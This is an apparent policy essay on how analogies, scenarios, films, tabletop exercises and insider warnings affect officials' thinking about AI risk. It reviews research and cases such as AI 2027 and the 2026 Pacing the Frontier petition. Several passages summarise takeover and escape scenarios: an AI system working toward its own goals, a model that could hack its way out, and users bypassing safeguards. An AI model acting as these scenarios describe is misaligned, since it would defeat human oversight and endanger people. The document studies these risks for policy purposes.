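Supporters and critics of these comparisons both assume that the choice of comparison affects what people want governments to do. The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 study in which Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people how to deal with rising crime in an invented city. People who read that crime was a "beast" were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to recommend policing and punishment than people who read that it was a "virus". But as Maas points out, most people in the "virus" group still recommended policing and punishment.

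Later work casts doubt on even that result. In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four experiments that included a version of the text without either metaphor. They found no difference between the metaphors' effects. People became more favourable to tougher enforcement as a result of reading about crime, whichever version they read.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, has tested metaphors for AI. The methods supplement to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in total. One metaphor compared AI to an amplifier that turns up the volume of any bias in its data. In earlier interviews, the researchers also tried comparing AI to steroids, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game. The institute's *Communicating the Social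 Implications of AI* (2026) recommends the amplifier metaphor, along with the idea that AI "echoes" an unequal society.

These surveys are large, but they are weak evidence about the effect of metaphors. FrameWorks compared people who read a message with people who read nothing, so any change could have come from the information in the message. In its own pilot survey of 250 people, a plain definition of AI alone improved understanding. Each survey also tested several messages on several sets of questions, and counted a difference as significant if there was less than a 5% chance of getting one that large by luck. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^20). The surveys also began in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and were about bias rather than catastrophe.

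Researchers have found clearer effects from frames, which emphasise one aspect of a subject without necessarily comparing it to anything. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, in which people who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier national survey that compared a text presenting AI as a Pandora's box with one presenting it as social progress, and also varied the pictures. The pictures alone had no effect on support for developing, funding or banning AI.

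Schiff and Schiff (2024) tested different ways of presenting AI to American state legislators and found narratives just as persuasive as expert information (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). A narrative can include an analogy, but it also contains people and events, so this result doesn't show which part was persuasive.

The evidence is therefore mixed, and none of these experiments tested the comparisons that policymakers argue about most. For example, none asked participants to choose rules for AI after hearing it compared to the atomic bomb or electricity. Participants also read one message at a time, while officials hear competing comparisons from lobbyists, scientists and each other. A single metaphor probably has less effect in a real debate than in an experiment, unless it becomes so common that people stop noticing it.

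### What an analogy can and cannot show

A single past case is enough to prove that something can happen. CFCs were useful and seemed harmless, but they damaged the whole planet for decades before anyone noticed. Cane toads show how this can happen with something that reproduces, which gives researchers a mechanism to look for in AI systems. History can also supply a tried remedy, such as the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl. To use such a remedy for AI, governments would have to check that the conditions that made it work for nuclear accidents also exist for AI.

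Historical analogies cannot show how likely a disaster is, because people can choose examples whose outcomes they already know. One adviser might tell a minister that AI is like asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs, which all turned out to be more dangerous than their makers had said. Another might compare it to the swine flu of 1976 and two other false alarms. Depending on the adviser, the minister would hear only about warnings that were right or only about warnings that were wrong.

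To get a probability, the advisers would need a list of all the serious warnings about new technologies, including forgotten ones, chosen without looking at the outcomes. They would also have to agree on which warnings were similar enough to count. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can do this for human extinction from AI, and the analogies give no reason to think otherwise. The minister would learn more by asking both advisers Alexander's question, because they would have to say what evidence about AI itself would change their minds.

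## Scenarios, films and exercises

When no past case is close enough to serve as an analogy, people who want officials to take a danger seriously can invent a case and present it as a film, a written scenario or an exercise. A scenario is a concrete story of how the future could unfold, and its writer need not claim that it will happen. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through the decisions they would make as an invented crisis develops.

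Stories may convey a risk when statistics fail to, because they resemble experience. They give people characters, places and a sequence of events to picture, and nobody has real memories of an unprecedented disaster to picture instead.

### Whether imagining an event makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the other students did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record.

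In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think that event more likely to happen to them. Imagining also affected behaviour. Some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television, while others imagined enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them.

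Imagining a risk can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented illness that was spreading on their campus. Some students imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. Others tried to imagine an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system, found this hard, and thought they were less likely to catch the illness than students who had only read the same description.

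*From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* notes that futures without precedent are harder to imagine than familiar ones. This is a problem for anyone warning about an unprecedented danger. Asking a minister to imagine "losing control of AI", without saying how it would happen, could make it seem less likely.

Newer experiments cast doubt on whether imagining a disaster has much effect on how people rate its risk. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, asked some of 277 participants in Norway to imagine sitting in a restaurant abroad and hearing explosions and shooting nearby. They rated the risk of terrorist attacks no higher than participants who had thought about terrorism abstractly or had not been asked to think about it. Perhaps terrorism was already so vivid that imagining it added nothing. Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, therefore tried floods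 and extreme temperatures, and again found no effect.

Bø and Wolff asked about risk, which includes how bad an event would be, whereas Carroll asked only what would happen. Their first experiment was also designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. Even so, the effect is probably smaller than the older studies found.

### Stories about the reader's own life

A story may have more effect if it is about the person reading it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story about themselves in a possible future. They tested it in an experiment with 1,007 American adults, using a story about cuts to science funding in which the participant had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist. A second experiment, with 894 people, used a story about a cyberattack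 on satellites. For comparison, some participants read an expert-written story on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The table shows the effects of writing a personal story, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.36 means the average person who wrote a story scored higher than about 64% of the comparison group.

| Topic | What changed | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
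|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | How close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite cyberattack | How close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite cyberattack | Support for the policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but only the satellite story had much effect on what people wanted the government to do. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this, because opinions on satellite security are less polarised. They also measured policy support differently in the two experiments, which could partly explain the result. The expert's story about science was a hopeful one about a girl cured of cancer, so the stories in that experiment differed in more than how personal they were.

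The effects on how close a risk felt were generally larger for people who knew little about the subject beforehand. This is encouraging for communicating unprecedented risks, which most people know little about. But the effects may be smaller for an official who has already heard several briefings on AI.

### Why details make a story convincing

Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%. Someone who finds every step believable may still feel that the whole story will probably happen.

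The Dutch local politicians made a similar mistake when they judged a specific event to be more likely than a general one that included it. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%, even though an invasion followed by a suspension could not be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

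Sceptics can take the arithmetic too far. It shows that one particular story is improbable, but a disaster can happen in many ways. If there were 20 routes to the same disaster, each with a 1% chance, and no two could happen together, the disaster would have a 20% chance. Refuting one scenario rules out only one route. Sceptics could also make almost any event look improbable by dividing its history into enough steps and ignoring that some steps make later ones nearly certain.

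In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) ran 13 experiments and found that describing more of an outcome's causes can make people think it less likely. A scenario writer may therefore persuade an audience more effectively by telling one story well than by listing every way a disaster could happen, although the list would give a more accurate picture of the risk.

People who base decisions on a single scenario are also more likely to anchor on their initial estimate of a risk and never properly revise it, according to Brookings (2020). Using several scenarios reduces the problem but does not remove it.

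### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and leaves the survivors in nearby Lawrence with radiation poisoning. Afterwards ABC broadcast a live debate about nuclear weapons, and Secretary of State George Shultz went on air to defend the government's policy.

William Adams and his colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans nationwide just before and just after the film's broadcast and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that the film had some effect on what viewers said they intended to do to help prevent nuclear war. Many viewers already feared nuclear war, and the film did not show whether more missiles or fewer would make it less likely.

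President Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 10 October, before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". The entry is unusually good evidence that a story affected a head of government. But Reagan also wrote that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, and he could have drawn both conclusions from his existing policy.

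People who credit the film with more influence usually point to Reagan's conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, or to the treaty he signed in 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. But Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In the autumn of 1983, he also received a sobering briefing on America's nuclear war plans, and Soviet officials reacted with alarm to a NATO exercise. American missiles began arriving in West Germany days after the broadcast, as planned, and the treaty came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow.

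According to a popular story, Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying that the film had helped bring about the treaty. Meyer later called this a myth. The diary supports the more modest claim that the film strengthened a fear Reagan already had. The film may have mattered more to him than to most viewers because he could act on that fear, but historians cannot know what he would have done without it.

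### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, a group of former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington for Dark Winter, an exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University and several policy institutes had written the scenario. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

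The players held three meetings of the National Security Council, covering about two weeks of the crisis. Doctors had found the first cases in Oklahoma, and the country had only about 12 million doses of vaccine. The players had to decide who would get them, whether to restrict travel, and how far the federal government could overrule the states. By the last meeting, smallpox had infected 16,000 people in 25 states and killed 1,000, and the vaccine was running out. The players also saw a forecast that, in the worst case, a million people could eventually die.

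That forecast depended on the assumption that each infected person would infect ten others at first. In December 2001 Raymond Gani and Steve Leach used records of past outbreaks to estimate a figure between 3.5 and 6. In the third round of infection, a single case would lead to 1,000 new cases at the exercise's rate, but only 125 if each person infected five others. An official who remembered the million deaths but not the assumption would have had an exaggerated idea of the danger.

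Congress discussed the exercise at a House hearing in July, and Nunn testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 5 September. Six days later terrorists attacked New York and Washington, and soon afterwards someone began posting anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. Randall Larsen, one of the exercise's designers, says he briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about Dark Winter on 20 September.

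The government then acted quickly. In October it announced that it wanted enough smallpox vaccine for every American, and in November it ordered 155 million doses. In June 2002 Congress passed a law to strengthen preparations for bioterrorism. That December President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and health workers. About 40,000 civilians took part, far fewer than the government had hoped.

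Not all of this can be attributed to Dark Winter. The government had ordered 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. In the 11 weeks between the exercise and the September attacks, officials discussed its lessons but did not start a programme close to the scale of the later one. The attacks changed the politics of terrorism so much that some new spending on biological defence was almost inevitable.

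The choice of disease is better evidence that Dark Winter mattered. After anthrax killed people, the government also spent heavily on smallpox, which, unlike anthrax, spreads from person to person. The exercise had given officials a memorable account of what smallpox could do, although experts had already warned about it for years, partly because the Soviet Union had produced it as a weapon. Dark Winter probably helped turn a general fear of terrorism into a specific plan, but nobody can say how much of the plan would have existed without it.

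### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the development of superhuman AI. Its writers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working towards goals of its own.

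The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps going and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and keeps control of its systems, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

The writers started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and published separate forecasts of computing power, AI progress and security. This is more work than most scenarios get, and the forecasts let readers check some of the assumptions instead of just accepting or rejecting the story.

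Vice President JD Vance, the most prominent known reader in government, said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* that he had read the story. Asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He had heard of the danger and took it seriously enough to discuss it, but the story also describes a race with China, which readers can use as an argument against slowing down.

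A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog listed several well-known critics of the work. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it should have gone to a journal for peer review, the psychologist Gary Marcus saw it as a narrative presented as a forecast, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy disputed its dates. Another commenter, a hardware engineer, objected that factories and robots improve one physical prototype at a time, however fast software advances.

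The most detailed technical criticism came from a blogger who writes as titotal. It concerned the "time horizon" of AI systems, which measures the length of the tasks they can do by how long a skilled person would need. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the previous one. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third 4.05. The total is:

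5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

On this assumption, the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, whether AI can do ten-minute or ten-second tasks today. Much of the forecast therefore depended on the shape of the curve, and the available data covered too short a period to establish that shape. The writers accepted some of titotal's points and later built a new model.

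The title has caused confusion as well. Kokotajlo told a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that the writers had never claimed to know when very advanced AI would arrive. His median was 2028, and he recalled that his co-writer Eli Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that the project had become known for 2027 anyway. This is a common problem with scenarios, because their writers have to date the events, while forecasters can spread probabilities over many years.

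At the end of 2025 the group moved its estimate for the full automation of coding back to around 2030 or later, and some people took this to mean that the scenario had failed. The group then brought its forecasts forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before that update, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

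Such large changes in 18 months show how uncertain the dates are, but revising them was still right because forecasts are more useful when they take account of new evidence. If AI does automate AI research in 2027, that will support only the first half of the story. The more frightening ending also requires that the AI seek power and that people fail to stop it.

### Using scenarios to estimate losses

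Analysts can use a scenario without believing that it will happen, as American insurers do for terrorism. In one government exercise, insurers had to suppose that a car bomb had exploded at 11 a.m. on a particular street corner in Atlanta and scattered radioactive caesium across the city. They then estimated what they would pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers. Nobody has ever carried out such an attack, but insurers can estimate their losses because they know which buildings and companies they cover.

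In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing the same for frontier AI. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. Relying on history alone leaves out the last two groups. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet, meaning the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

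In one procedure, a team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have stopped it. A separate group of experienced underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause. An agency combines these estimates with any evidence from real events, publishes the results and repeats the process with another story. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help produce a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

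Suppose AI has never caused a catastrophe, so an estimate of the expected annual loss based only on the past is zero. Underwriters then study two scenarios. They give the first a 1 in 1,000 annual chance and a cost of $50 billion, which adds $50 million to the expected annual loss. They give the second a 1 in 10,000 annual chance and a cost of $2 trillion, which adds $200 million. The estimate is now $250 million a year, and readers can see that most of it comes from the second scenario.

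Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters independent of each other, which is sensible because people who have spent weeks on a story may find it too easy to imagine. They also expect the method to reduce some fears, since an underwriter who judges each step in an alarming story may find several that are unlikely.

The method is better at showing which events could be expensive than how likely they are. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to estimate only losses, which they know how to do. For an AI catastrophe, underwriters would be guessing at the odds much as other forecasters do. They would also have to decide how wide a group of similar events each story represents, because the chance of an attack on exactly that corner at exactly that time is practically zero. The probability they give would depend on how wide they make that group.

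### Using scenarios to test governments and policies

A scenario can reveal a gap in a government's plans even if nobody knows how likely the scenario is. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) described three possible emergencies in the United States: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the federal government would find out and what it could do.

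In the story about loss of control, a company uses a new model to automate its own research. Some employees fear the model will soon be able to hack its way out, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, regular interviews with company employees, and government auditors working inside the companies. These measures would be useful even if the rest of the story were wrong, because employees could also report a stolen model or a concealed accident.

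AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a similar test for policies. Anyone who supports a policy should try to write a believable story in which it makes things better. For example, people who want the United States to beat China to human-level AI would have to explain what the United States would do with its lead before China caught up. A government that plans to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI would have to explain which jobs AI would leave for them.

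The method has also changed at least one plan. When the AI Futures Project wrote a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to a pause, it realised that neither country could reliably check the other's compliance, so it added, earlier in the story, an urgent programme to develop verification technology. This is a modest example, because the plan was the group's own rather than a government's, but it shows how writing out the steps can expose something missing.

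Writers can cheat without noticing by having everyone behave conveniently. The AI Futures Project suggests checking whether each person, company and country in the story is following its own interests. A commenter replied that national leaders often act from ego or whim. Another pointed out that every story also makes assumptions about who has authority to decide and who will obey. The test is therefore better at exposing bad plans than at showing that a plan is good, since a believable story in which a policy works needs only one lucky sequence of events.

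Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried to automate part of this work. They had a language model rewrite short stories about harms from AI, such as political manipulation, as if various measures were in force. Another model, matched to ratings from ordinary people, then scored how severe and widespread the harm seemed in the original and rewritten stories. The 31 possible measures against political manipulation could be combined in more than two billion ways, far too many for people to read a story about each.

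These scores measure how much less harmful a story sounds, not how much harm a policy would prevent. Barnett and colleagues say so, and recommend using the method to choose which policies to study further. A policy that sounds effective in a short story could still fail because nobody enforces it.

Governments have started to write scenarios for similar purposes. In 2026, the British government's science office, GO-Science, published five in *AI Scenarios 2030*. The scenarios combine six major uncertainties in different ways and leave out any new British policy, so that departments can test their own policies against each future. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start assessing the most challenging possibilities immediately.

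### AI exercises with officials

RAND, an American research organisation, has run more AI crisis exercises than anyone else known to have published on them. Girven describes 52 two-hour sessions in a year, using nine scenarios. They added up to more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds.

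In one scenario from *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players form a mock committee of the president's top security advisers and respond to a "robot insurgency". Another scenario from *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), run ten times with 119 participants, begins with the accidental release of a virus that someone designed with AI. The participants included senior government officials, so these exercises reach people who might one day have to make such decisions.

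*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the ministers' own government, to carry out cyberattacks. The ministers could put pressure on its developer, but doing so meant admitting that their government had supported a dangerous product. In the second round, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

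The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also depended on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Afterwards they wanted three things that don't require anyone to believe a particular forecast about AI: agreed thresholds for declaring an emergency, independent experts who could test models, and a review of how exposed important systems were to attack.

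Shamir and colleagues report what the officials discussed and recommended, but this does not show whether the exercise changed their minds. Officials who agree to spend a day on AI risks may already be worried, and almost any invented crisis will make people want better preparation.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers 89 people gave to the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

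The audience had chosen to attend an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and there was no comparison group, so these figures are weak evidence of how officials would respond to an exercise. But RAND could easily borrow the method. It could ask officials the same questions before a session, just after it and six months later, and compare their answers with those of officials who had only read a briefing. It could also check whether the participants' departments had changed any plans. With hundreds of sessions, RAND should be able to detect even a small effect.

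### From an exercise to a working plan

The clearest result of an AI exercise so far is a guide to cooperation during attacks on AI systems, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in January 2025. In June 2024 CISA brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry to rehearse a response to such an attack. *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise (2025)* reports that the agency used this session and a second one in San Francisco to prepare the guide. CISA had intended to write it anyway, so the exercises probably influenced its contents more than the decision to produce it.

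The table compares the evidence for the three kinds of scenario. Where a result is empty, nobody has shown an effect, but there may have been one.

| Format | Attention | Beliefs | Plans | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | About 100 million viewers | Little change among the public, some effect on Reagan | None shown | None shown |
| Dark Winter | Two congressional hearings before the attacks | Nobody measured them | Probably influenced smallpox plans | Effect inseparable from the attacks |
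| *AI 2027* | Readers included the vice president | Nobody measured them | None shown in government | None shown |
| AI tabletop exercises | Hundreds of sessions, some with senior officials | Nobody measured them | Contributed to CISA's guide | None shown |

Exercises may reveal problems without leading to action. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not prepared for one. Most of the recommendations had not been fully carried out when Covid-19 arrived. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise revealed confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of medical supplies, and both problems reappeared within months in the real pandemic.

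Officials in both countries had already experienced the problem in rehearsal, but they lacked the money, time or authority to fix it, or thought other work more urgent. An exercise is therefore more likely to be worth an official's time if someone has agreed in advance to respond to its findings, with a budget and a deadline. Otherwise, participants may remember the simulated crisis vividly but return to the same plans.

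## Warnings from experts and insiders

A researcher who warns that people could lose control of AI has no past cases to point to, unlike a doctor who warns about a drug that has already harmed patients. Officials therefore cannot check the researcher's warning against experience. They can examine the reasoning behind it, but few have the training or the time, so in practice they have to decide whether to trust the researcher.

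Policymakers have reasons to be wary of warnings from experts and insiders. An employee of an AI company may want to impress investors, and a campaigner may want donations. Even someone with no selfish motive might exaggerate to get people to act.

### Why people may ignore an honest expert

A warning can be useless just because people suspect it is exaggerated. In *Cassandra's Curse*, the economist Colo (2022) modelled an expert who cares only about the good of society but whom people still ignore. Colo and Pommey (2026) extended the model in *Communication Failure*.

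Suppose several factories empty waste into a lake that they all use. Each knows how much money this saves, but not how much harm the waste does. A scientist knows the answer and can tell them, but cannot prove it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Each factory counts only the harm to itself, while the scientist counts the harm to all of them.
2. Even if the factories knew the truth, they would empty more waste into the lake than the scientist wants.
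3. The scientist could reduce the waste by exaggerating the harm.
4. The factories know this. If the scientist would have a reason to raise the alarm whatever the truth was, an alarm tells them nothing.
5. They ignore it and act on what they believed beforehand.

The scientist may be completely honest, and the factories have no way to tell.

The problem gets worse as the number of factories grows, because each one then bears a smaller share of the total harm. Let h be the harm to a single factory. Before the scientist speaks, the factories expect it to be h_avg, and the lowest value it could have is h_low. Colo and Pommey prove that with n factories, under some technical assumptions, no information gets through if:

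h_avg ≤ n × h_low

The left side is the harm each factory already takes into account, and the right side is the least the scientist could ever want it to take into account. If h is equally likely to be any value from 1 to 9, its average is 5, so five factories are enough to make communication impossible.

With only two factories, a scientist who discovered that h was 1 would want each factory to act as if h were 2. The factories already act as if h were 5, so the scientist would have a reason to reassure them. Alarms can be informative if the scientist sometimes has a reason to reassure instead.

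Colo and Pommey conclude that experts have better prospects with a few political decision-makers than with the general public. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because a handful of companies and governments control most of its development. Experts also disagree about whether the danger is real at all, so h_low may be close to zero. If it is, the model's condition for complete failure does not hold even for a large group, and an expert can convey at least roughly whether the danger is mild or severe. Colo and Pommey also conclude that experts can gain credibility by admitting how uncertain they are.

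The model leaves out a lot, including that real experts have reputations to protect and can sometimes produce evidence that others can check. But its main idea has some support. Colo and Pommey cite experiments by the political scientist Arthur Lupia, in which people believed speakers who seemed to be knowledgeable and to share their interests. Once he accounted for those two things, the speaker's political party made no further difference. A later study of climate policy found that shared interests mattered more than competence. Insiders at AI companies are therefore in an awkward position, since they know the most about the technology but many of them own part of the company that sells it.

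### What makes a warning more believable

A warning is more credible when the speaker has given something up to make it. Someone who leaves a well-paid job to issue a warning is less likely to be doing it for money. But the sacrifice is evidence only of the speaker's sincerity, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Agreement among rivals also makes a warning more credible, since competitors seldom have the same reasons to mislead. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. Colo and Pommey treat experts as a single voice, but they note that in some other models, several experts who report at the same time can reveal the whole truth. A thousand signatures under one text are weaker evidence than a thousand separate reports, because the signatories may have read the same arguments and talked to each other.

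Demonstrations let policymakers act with less trust in the people warning them. The Commerce Department, for example, did not have to believe a forecast to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026. But a demonstration only shows what a system does now, and connecting that behavior to a catastrophe takes further argument.

Experts can also state in advance what would prove them wrong. A researcher might say that they would halve their estimate of the risk if the next two generations of models passed a particular test. Someone who intended to raise the alarm whatever happened would find it hard to make that promise. Such a promise also answers Alexander's question, which Neustadt and May wanted officials to ask about their own presumptions.

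### The Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak freely.

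Because the statement was a single sentence, people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it, but governments still had to work out what to do. Most signatories gave up very little by signing, and the statement contained no evidence that a sceptic could check.

Leaders in Washington, London and Brussels discussed the danger from AI in 2023, and that November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Others thought the subject was getting too much attention. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, and a *Washington Post* article that called the risk purely hypothetical.

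### Pacing the Frontier

The Pacing the Frontier petition appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It had 1,134 signatories at launch. According to a copy of the list posted online (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous.

The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. This might include a reliable way to check that a rival had slowed down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their text does not mention extinction. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

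In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought this caution was wise because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on whether one was needed or how bad the risks were. The signatories did disagree. One OpenAI researcher described a "deadly race" that companies had to slow down to survive, while a colleague opposed stopping.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the petition was too soft. It opens with the statement that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compared the situation to one in which engineers disagree about whether a bridge has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing. He argued that the authorities would close the bridge at once, and nobody would begin by praising its potential to improve commutes.

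Mowshowitz is probably right that a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. But because almost anyone can accept this wording, a minister who reads the list cannot tell whether a given signatory thinks disaster is likely or only wants a sensible backup plan.

Agreement between the companies was partial. According to one outside count that used employee numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the launch, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Many of those who hadn't signed may never have seen the petition. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was full of "doom".

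The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports three objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the companies could simply stop. Others suspected them of wanting rules that would keep out new competitors.

Sinofsky's point is only partly fair. A company can stop its own work but not its rivals', which is why the signatories wanted an international system. But a company that really feared its own technology could make some sacrifice without waiting for that system, and its warning would be more believable if it did.

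### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Coxon gave up the chance to own shares in Anthropic to say this. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left the company after only four months, two months before he would have owned any. He still had shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

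Several colleagues publicly supported Coxon while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI follow human intentions, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent AI. Another researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

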